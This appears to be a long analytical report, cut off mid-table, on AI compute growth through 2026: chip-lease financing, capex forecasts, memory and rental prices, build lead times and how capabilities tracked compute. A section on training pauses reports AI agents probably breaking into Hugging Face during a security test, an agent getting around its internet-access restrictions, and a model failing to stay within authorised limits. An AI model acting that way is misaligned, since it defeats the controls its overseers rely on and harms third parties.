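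1. AI XPV Platform borrows the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive. It expects to have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027.
2. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy them.
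5. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the senior lenders, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

The debt has three parts. Lenders in the first two get their money back before lenders in the third.

| Part | Amount | Lenders | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Banks | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
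| A2 | $24 billion | Institutional investors, including Apollo's insurer Athene | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | Investors willing to take Anthropic's credit risk | 8.5% | No |

The difference between 5.75% and 8.5% roughly indicates the guarantee's value. On $24 billion, another 2.75 percentage points would cost $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit, because A2 lenders also get repaid before B lenders.

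The B lenders and the owner take the first losses, but their $5.3 billion covers only 15% of the deal. So Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic defaulted early and the chips sold for much less than they cost. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* reports that investors disagree about how quickly AI chips lose value, and that some prospective lenders declined because they would have to supply the money in stages, which can reduce their return.

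Anthropic's data centres have similar financing. Companies set up for five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75%, which suggests that lenders see considerable risk even with Google's support.

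Anthropic announced this building programme in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was less than $9 billion, and lenders have since supplied nearly $50 billion for it. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in the labs' compute. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because much of the money was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Forkast claims that Anthropic secured $71 billion of chip-lease debt in about 60 days, which would mean it closed at least one more deal of similar size.

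We can't tell from deals of this size whether the same method can support much larger ones. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $690 billion of debt for chips and about $210 billion for data centres. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, it could owe up to $580 billion.

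A guarantee on that scale would also be less reliable than the one for a single deal. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell sharply, and Broadcom's own sales and the price of used chips would probably fall at the same time. Lenders might then demand higher rates or more money from the owners, which would slow the labs' growth before the lending stopped.

The labs also have to earn enough to make the payments. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average more per year than its present revenue run rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic can pay easily if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation. So financing deals like these can bring spending forward by several years, but revenue eventually has to pay for it.

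### Railways and telecoms

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. Earlier investment booms give some idea of how much an economy will put into one technology. US telecom investment peaked at a little over 1% of GDP around 2000, and economic historians estimate that British railway investment peaked at about 7% in 1847.

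The AI boom has probably passed the telecom boom as a share of the economy but is still far below the railway boom. If the US share kept growing 1.7x a year from 1.4%, it would reach the railway boom's 7% in early 2029. British railway investment fell steeply after its peak, as many lines earned less than their investors had hoped.

AI investment could stop short of the railway figure or exceed it. A railway line could carry trains for many decades, whereas Alphabet writes off its servers over six years. Because AI companies must replace their equipment much sooner, investment at the same share of GDP leaves them with less long-lasting equipment. On the other hand, AI systems could eventually do a much wider range of work than trains, so investors might be willing to spend more.

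Comparing AI spending with US GDP can also be misleading. The 1.4% covers investment in the United States, while the hyperscalers' capex covers data centres worldwide. Worldwide AI capex of $1 trillion is about 3% of US GDP but less than 1% of world output. Savers around the world can fund the industry, so the share of world output is a better measure of how much money is available. The US share is more useful for judging how much of the country's construction, electricity and labour the industry needs.

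### Why analysts keep raising their forecasts

Analysts on average expect hyperscaler capex to rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat until 2030, according to Vanguard's figures. If they are right, the 1.7x trend will end within months.

Forecasts of 2026 capex made in December and January were far too low, which is a reason for caution about the forecast for 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) reported in December that forecasters widely expected the five hyperscalers to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, an increase of 36%. The increase in Vanguard's figures is 87%. The Next Web (2026) reports that the average Wall Street forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. These forecasts may not cover the same companies. If the forecast for 2027 is too low by as much as January's was for 2026, capex that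 year will be about $1.65 trillion, more than double the 2026 total.

Analysts probably underestimate growth because they rely on what the companies announce. The four largest companies raised their planned 2026 spending from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. None of them has published a figure for 2028 or later, so the forecasts may be flat after 2027 mostly because analysts lack information. Relying on announcements would also make analysts late to spot a fall. Capex fell by about 3% in 2023, so a pause would have a precedent.

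An abrupt fall is less likely now because the companies have already committed to so much future spending. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capex for 2026. The commitments run for several years, and some cover energy and inventory, so they don't guarantee that its spending will keep growing.

The disagreement over capex has little effect on how long the labs can keep expanding their compute at the present rate. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, capex followed analysts' forecasts, and price-performance improved 1.49x a year, the stock would reach about 257 million by the end of 2028. If Anthropic and OpenAI together started with a fifth of the stock and quadrupled their compute each year, they would need 256 million by then, or practically all of it. Raising capex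 by half in 2027 and every later year would delay that point by only about five months.

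## What more money buys when chips, memory and power are scarce

The estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI could need almost all the world's AI chips by the end of 2028 assumes that price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year. In 2026, chips, memory and rented computing power became scarcer and more expensive. Part of the extra spending went to higher prices instead of more compute, so a forecaster who counts only dollars will overestimate how fast compute is growing.

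### If spending rises 70% and prices rise 20%

Suppose a company spends $100 on chips that cost $1 each. The next year it spends $170, but the same chips cost $1.20:

170 ÷ 1.20 = 142 chips

It gets 42% more chips, although it spends 70% more. Of the extra $70, about $28 pays for higher prices.

Microsoft's plans for 2026 come close to this example. In April it expected to spend $190 billion on capex, up 61% from the year before, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of this to higher prices for components such as chips, RTÉ reports. At the old prices, the same purchases would have cost $165 billion, or 40% more than in 2025. Higher prices therefore account for about a third of the increase.

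Accounting can also change a company's reported spending without changing what it buys. In July Microsoft forecast capex of only $175 billion for the year, because it had changed how it accounts for long-term data-centre leases. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans had not changed.

Better chips can offset higher prices. If new chips would have improved price-performance by 1.49x, a 20% price rise reduces the gain to 1.24x. If spending grows 1.7x a year, new computing power then grows 2.1x a year instead of 2.5x. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a time horizon that would have doubled every 12 months would double every 15 months if prices rose 20% every year. If prices rose only once, computing power would return to its old growth rate afterwards, but from a lower level than it would have reached without the rise.

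How much spending goes into higher prices depends on how quickly suppliers can raise output. If a 1% rise in price leads them to sell η% more computing power, then on a logarithmic scale

growth of compute = η/(1 + η) × growth of spending

If suppliers can't produce any more, η is zero and extra spending by the industry only raises prices. In the example above, η is about 2, so two-thirds of the growth in spending becomes growth in compute. Over several years η should be larger, because high prices pay for new factories. A single lab can get more compute than the formula gives by outbidding other buyers, even if suppliers' total output doesn't change.

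### Why price-performance improves in jumps

Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 because most buyers were still choosing the same chip. It jumped when they switched to Blackwell chips such as the GB200 and GB300. The table uses Epoch AI's sales data to compare purchases before and after the switch. The first column gives each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

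| Chip | Performance per dollar | Share of spending, spring 2024 | Share of spending, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, a weaker chip for China | 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 70% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | 0% | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 and Google TPU v6e | 4.2 to 5.9 | under 1% | 5% |
| Others | 1.6, later 2.4 | 19% | 15% |

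The spending-weighted average rose from about 1.0 to 2.3. If buyers had still been choosing H100s at the end of 2025, the same money would have bought less than half as much computing power. The H100's value for money improved only slowly, as its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Forecasts for the next year or two therefore depend heavily on when the next generation of chips reaches buyers in large numbers.

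The data stop at the end of 2025, and every chip except the H100 and H200 has one fixed price throughout, so the 49% trend doesn't reflect the price increases of 2026.

Amazon's and Google's chips look cheap in the table partly because Epoch AI counts what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. A lab that rents Google's chips also pays Google a margin, so it gets less for its money than the table suggests.

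Performance in FLOP may also understate what newer hardware can do for users. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6x. A company that mainly serves customers could therefore be getting more from its spending than price-performance figures show.

### Memory takes a larger share of the cost

AI chips need fast memory close to the processor, called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that this memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The rise is less certain than those figures suggest, because allowing for errors in all component costs at once gives overlapping ranges of 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%.

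Companies spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Higher prices explain only part of this, because newer chips also carry more memory, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data, so components made up roughly a quarter of the purchase price and memory about a sixth. If memory prices doubled and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, chip prices would rise by about 16%.

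SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading towards four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers responded by raising their prices by far more than their costs had risen. Some data-centre operators then delayed or abandoned projects because they no longer expected to earn enough, so in those cases higher prices reduced the supply of computing power.

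In April, Meta (2026) raised its forecast for 2026 capex from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It gave higher component prices as the main reason and extra data-centre costs as a smaller one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned memory in particular, according to Infocom. But this explains only the $10 billion revision. Meta had already planned a large increase from the $72 billion it spent in 2025. That plan may also have allowed for some price rises, but Meta doesn't say how much.

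### Renting chips became more expensive

Rents normally fall as chips age and better ones appear, but H100 rents rose after Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis reports that before late 2025, most people in the market expected a sharp fall.

Several companies track these rents, including SemiAnalysis, which follows one-year contracts. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) gives figures from the data firm Silicon Data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from another data firm, Ornn Data, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports them.

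| Source | Chip | Period | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August 2026 | Just under $2 to nearly $3 |
| Silicon Data | B200 | January to August 2026 | Just under $5 to about $5.50–5.80 |
| Ornn Data | H100 | January to October 2026 | Up 35% |
| Ornn Data | B200 | January to October 2026 | Up 120% |
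| Ornn Data | H200 | January to October 2026 | Up 160% |

All three sources found that rents had risen, but they disagree about how much. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives different figures from the same Ornn Data series, including rises of 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. The two articles may differ because they describe different measures. According to Asianet Newsable, rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips had lost value steadily over six years, and the rises in the other article cover the same range.

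The sources also disagree about rental prices in early 2026. In Ornn's data, H100 and B200 rents at one point fell about 23% below their January level, while SemiAnalysis saw contract prices rising quickly. SemiAnalysis says most computing power is traded through private contracts, and that posted prices lag behind contract prices. But it sells data on this market and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure prices.

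Posted prices show a sharper split between new and old chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the rise could come from changes in which chips were listed, because each month's median covers only the chips on offer at the time.

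At SemiAnalysis's prices, $1 million bought about 588,000 H100-hours in October 2025 and 426,000 in March 2026. A lab that quadrupled its budget over that period and spent it all at those prices would have received only 2.9 times as much computing power. The effect on the largest labs was smaller, because they rent most of their capacity on contracts of four or five years. But SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so a lab that needed more at short notice had to compete for the little remaining.

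High rents also encourage owners to keep old chips running. If spending stayed flat and chips stopped improving, keeping each chip for seven years instead of five would raise the world's eventual stock from about 67 million H100-equivalents to about 93 million. So scarcity can increase the total supply of compute, even though a dollar rents less of it.

### Each tenfold increase takes about a year longer

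Some delays remain even when a company can afford the higher prices. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that investment in compute would slow because large projects take longer to build and because investors want to see results before they fund the next project.

Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand compute about tenfold at a time, releasing a product and seeing what it earns before deciding whether to continue. A company that was certain of its returns might expand a thousandfold at once. But the hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost around $10 trillion, and investors would lose an enormous sum if they were wrong about the returns.

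The time between steps depends on the lead time, which is the time from deciding on a project to using it. It grows because larger projects run into new constraints:

| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Less than $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
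| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but tens of thousands take months to order and deliver. Hundreds of thousands often need a new building. For even larger orders, chip makers have to expand their production too. The machines for upgrading a factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and bring production up to standard. TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, made 1 million to 2 million H100s in 2024. A $300 billion order could be for tens or hundreds of millions of chips, more than existing factories could produce.

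From the first row to the last, investment rises about 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by about four and a half years, or roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase in investment.

Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which they thought had more than $15 billion worth of compute. Its spending on compute had grown about 2.2x in a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have its first trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Edelman and Ho expected the extra lead time to delay it until about 2035.

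Five years is a long delay for this increase. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would add less than two years. Edelman and Ho get a larger figure by letting the delays accumulate, but their brief description of the calculation makes it hard to check. They also say the extra lead time could be four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, although elsewhere in the essay they use about a year.

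Edelman and Ho give other reasons why the delay could be shorter. Better tests of models' economic value might let investors judge returns without waiting for a product. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Automation might eventually speed up construction too. But Edelman and Ho doubt that companies can shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown, and they may have missed other bottlenecks.

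The argument is about a lab's total compute. Training runs could keep growing for a while after growth in the total slows, if labs give training a larger share. Edelman and Ho thought labs could continue to increase training compute by 5x for another year or two this way.

### What has happened to build times since

So far, companies have expanded faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. OpenAI's compute spending is now growing 3x a year, according to Epoch AI. Using that rate in their simple extrapolation brings the trillion-dollar cluster forward to 2029, before allowing for delays. Investors have also funded large projects before seeing what the previous ones earned, as lenders did for Anthropic.

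Build times have stayed within the table's range. Epoch AI reports that developers can build a one-gigawatt data centre in about 2.1 years. Edelman and Ho cited Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as an example of a long project, expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, although it still had no working capacity in the spring of 2026.

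Individual sites have grown especially fast. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The largest now, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million.

The sites due to open next suggest a slower pace. If Hyperion opens on schedule and sets the next record at 3.7 million, the record will have doubled about every 11 months between now and then. At the old pace, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI may not know about every large project, but sites take two years to build, so most of those opening by that date should already be under construction. The slower pace fits Edelman and Ho's prediction, though companies can also spread their compute over more sites.

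Lead times also affect how quickly higher prices can end a shortage. If memory plants take as long as the chip factories in the table, companies that responded to the prices of early 2026 by upgrading a plant would get the extra output around 2028. A new plant would start producing in 2030 or 2031. Until then, buyers would mostly compete for memory from existing plants.

### Power and local opposition

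The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Edelman and Ho assumed two to three years for AI projects, because companies with urgent demand might overcome some of the usual obstacles. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a report on China's market for computing power, says that Chinese companies are adding computing equipment quickly but that construction of the electricity grid can't speed up as much.

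The price of electricity is a much smaller problem than getting enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to operate. Doubling the operating costs would add only about 2% of the construction cost each year. A company could easily pay more for power, but it may still have to wait for a new plant or connection if the local grid has no spare capacity.

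Permits can add years. Edelman and Ho note that US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though they expected the current government to move faster. Residents who oppose a data centre or power line can delay it by challenging its permits, or stop it altogether. A company can offer them money or lower electricity bills, but they may refuse.

### When labs stopped training for safety reasons

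AI labs themselves caused some delays in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that during a security test its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

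OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

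OpenAI had the money and the chips to continue, but it needed time to understand what had gone wrong and build better safeguards. More spending on staff or tests might have sped this up, but more training compute would not have.

The pauses were short compared with the time horizon's doubling time. If the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, two weeks without any improvement in OpenAI's models would have left it about 8% shorter. The actual effect was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and its researchers could use the chips for other work. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2.

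Spending and progress could diverge much more clearly in a longer pause. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or nearly $2 billion every two weeks. Much of that is rent it must pay whether or not it is training models, so its spending could keep rising even if a pause stopped its progress.

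## Whether capabilities slowed when growth in computing power slowed

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to affect any measure of capability. Longer slowdowns provide a better test. The largest training runs barely grew between 2018 and 2021, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the model before it, and sales of new AI computing capacity have grown much more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023. AI systems kept improving in all three cases, which seems to support extrapolating capabilities without looking at inputs.

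This has four possible explanations. Capability may not depend much on the input that slowed. Developers may have moved compute to another use, such as reinforcement learning or running models for longer. A slowdown may take a year or more to affect new models. Or a one-off gain, such as a new training method, may have hidden the effect. These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027 to 2029, when Anthropic and OpenAI may run out of chips to take over from other users.

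### The lull of 2018 to 2021

The compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, then less than once in the next three years, according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. The table gives its estimates for several well-known systems and Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3.

| System | Date | Task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
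| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Playing Go | 2×10²³ |
| AlphaFold | 2018 | Predicting the shapes of proteins | 1×10²⁰ |
| BigGAN | 2018 | Generating images | 3×10²¹ |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | Playing StarCraft | 6×10²² |
| Meena | 2020 | Conversation | 1.8×10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Writing text | 3×10²³ |

To stay on OpenAI's trend, a developer would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute by 2021, at an estimated cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

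The lull depends on a few uncertain estimates. An earlier calculation for AlphaStar gave 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, which would have put it roughly on the trend. It assumed that 600 versions had each trained for 14 days. The note's author thought the 14 days covered all of them together, and used figures from a later scientific paper to get 2×10²³. A reader then pointed out that the author had confused chips with boards that hold several chips, and correcting this lowered the estimate to the 6×10²² in the table.

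AI research produced major results during these years. AlphaFold won an international contest in predicting protein structures with about a three-thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 used. AlphaStar reached StarCraft's highest league with less than a third of AlphaGo Zero's compute. GPT-3 could do many language tasks when given only a few examples. But no index tracks general capability across the whole period. METR's trend begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so we can't compare it with an earlier rate.

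Epoch AI's later analysis suggests a milder slowdown. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, growth in compute slowed to 4.2x a year around 2018, though the change could have happened anywhere from late 2016 to August 2019. This result excludes AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master because they used most of their compute to simulate games and were far larger than other systems of their time. Including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3x a year.

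Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI estimated that computing power for the same kind of models grew 6.9x a year. Going from 6.9x to 4.2x a year reduces the growth rate by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. If progress had slowed in proportion, a capability that had doubled every seven months would have doubled every nine or ten months. Researchers had no measure precise enough to detect a slowdown that small.

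The compute used for language models was also growing much faster than the record across all AI systems. GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last. Epoch AI found that growth in the largest language models didn't slow to about 5x a year until around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest systems in other fields.

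The best explanation for continued progress in language is that developers moved compute from games to language, where it had more effect. The move to the Transformer design also gave a one-off gain. AlphaFold is evidence that some results depend little on the size of the largest training run. Slower growth in compute may also have affected capabilities later, but there isn't enough capability data to test this.

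Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown in compute growth to the need for large dedicated clusters once experiments passed about 10²² FLOP. Before 2018, researchers could expand quickly because their experiments were small compared with the hardware available. The need for larger clusters would be a much bigger obstacle in 2027 to 2029. Language models could grow quickly in 2019 because other systems had already shown that much larger runs were possible. Today's largest runs are language models, so developers have no larger systems to catch up with.

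### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 less than six months later, in August. Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of about 12 points, although GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to OpenAI finding a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which refines a model after it has learned to predict text. In 2024, they developed reasoning methods that made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

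In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, matching that model's performance takes only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These figures are rough, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't:

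1. Post-training needs many experiments, and each one takes more time and compute on a larger model.
2. It also needs high-quality tasks and data, which take time to prepare.
3. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.
4. A smaller model is cheaper to run for users, although OpenAI could also have trained a small model on a larger one's outputs.

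Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this a disaster. More pre-training still improved models, though. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and scored at least as well as this estimate predicted. But reasoning methods improved models more cheaply than additional pre-training did.

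The ECI scores also support this. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scored 142.7 in December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5 came out. Much of the 12-point difference therefore comes from comparing a reasoning model with one that lacked this training. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points more than the previous best model, o3-pro, released two months earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, not only GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of less than 1.6x a year, compared with 5x for the most compute-intensive models. The largest models weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals.

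A forecaster who relied on the compute used in the best model's final training run would therefore have predicted far too little progress. But OpenAI was using more compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Even if GPT-5's final run had cost $200 million, that would have been about 2% of the 2025 total. Compute moved from pre-training to post-training and experiments, so GPT-5 is weak evidence that OpenAI could have made the same progress without spending more.

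The saving was also partly a one-off. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that initially cost $2 million would cost $200 million after eight months and $2 billion after a year. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this growth probably couldn't last much more than a year.

It therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't yet check this reliably. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 had come out a year earlier, so if training compute had kept growing 5x a year, the largest run would have been about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either a developer had trained a larger model without releasing enough information to identify it, or the largest training run had again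 stopped growing.

### Chip sales slowed while capabilities sped up

The computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and about 2.5x a year from 2024. On a logarithmic scale, growth fell by almost half. The ECI frontier had been rising by 6 points a year, and after the first reasoning models appeared it rose by 14 points a year. If capabilities had slowed in proportion to computing power, it would have risen by only about 3.

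The figure for 2023 is unusual because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the success of ChatGPT. More recent sales also depend on the timing of new chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the quarter that ended in July 2026, but the computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

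Chip sales to the whole industry are a poor measure of the compute behind the best models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute grew about 4x a year while growth in industry sales fell. OpenAI could do this by renting a larger share of the world's chips, so the slowdown in sales hadn't yet slowed compute growth at one of the labs producing the best models.

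A delay between chip sales and new models could also explain some of the results. New chips may take three to six months to start working in a data centre, and a developer then needs several more months to train a model. The surge of 2023 could have contributed to the rapid progress of late 2024 and 2025. But if slower sales affected new models after one or two years, progress should have slowed by 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 on the index, slightly above the 165.3 implied by the existing trend. Slower sales may not have affected new models yet, but only if the delay is longer than two years or the lab's rising share of chips has extended it.

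Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models worked best overall. Reasoning models showed an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

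The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Its tasks differ from those that developers have emphasised in reinforcement learning, because models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. There was also only about a year of earlier data, so a change would have been hard to detect. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

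The timing of the acceleration doesn't clearly identify its cause either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Developers also introduced reasoning, expanded reinforcement learning and began running models for longer at about the same time, so we can't measure their separate effects from these trends. *General capability* gives a more sceptical explanation, that the benchmarks may have made both the ECI and METR's horizon appear to accelerate, in which case the agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seems.

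Even if the acceleration is real, it could be temporary. Epoch AI's two trend lines were about 5 points apart at the launch of the first reasoning models. Extending the older line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, compared with 162 on the newer line. About 5 of those 18 extra points came from the initial jump and the other 13 from faster progress afterwards. That faster progress could still be the result of a one-off change, because developers expanded reinforcement learning over several years rather than all at once, which could make the line steeper until they finished.

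### Capacity to run agents grew faster than raw compute

Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6x. On a logarithmic scale, agent capacity grew 60% faster.

The measure of capacity to run agents estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. It assumes that a model has already stored 262,000 tokens of earlier work and processes about 1,000 new ones for each request, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). This work requires a lot of fast memory and fast connections between chips, as well as fast arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of it as the H200, a much larger advantage than its raw speed suggests. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's computing power but about 73%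 of the world's capacity to run agents.

This probably helped training as well as use, because reinforcement learning requires running a model many times. Chips that run models more efficiently let a developer do more reinforcement learning on the same budget, a gain that a forecaster who counted only FLOP would have missed.

The real gain may be smaller than 4.6x, because the measure leaves out how well software uses the chips. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with the model Kimi K3, the chip processed about half as much as calculated. Growth should also slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the total can't keep growing 4.6x at that rate of sales. And the next step, from the GB300 to the Rubin-based VR200, should increase capacity per chip by about 2.2x instead of 8x.

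Demand may already be growing faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that customers who need the best models will have to pay more, while others move to smaller ones. Labs would then have to choose between using their chips to train the next model and using them to run the current one. If they shifted chips toward running the current model, they could earn more revenue but make less progress with the same total compute.

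### What each explanation predicts for 2027 to 2029

Suppose the frontier labs' compute grows 4x in 2027, then 2.5x a year in 2028 and 2029 because they have run out of chips to take over. The annual growth rate then falls by about a third on a logarithmic scale. The next table starts from an ECI score of 170 at the start of 2027, where Epoch AI's trend line would put it.

| Explanation for past progress | Points gained in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 | Score at the end of 2029 |
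|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doesn't depend on growth in compute | 14 | 14 | 14 | 212 |
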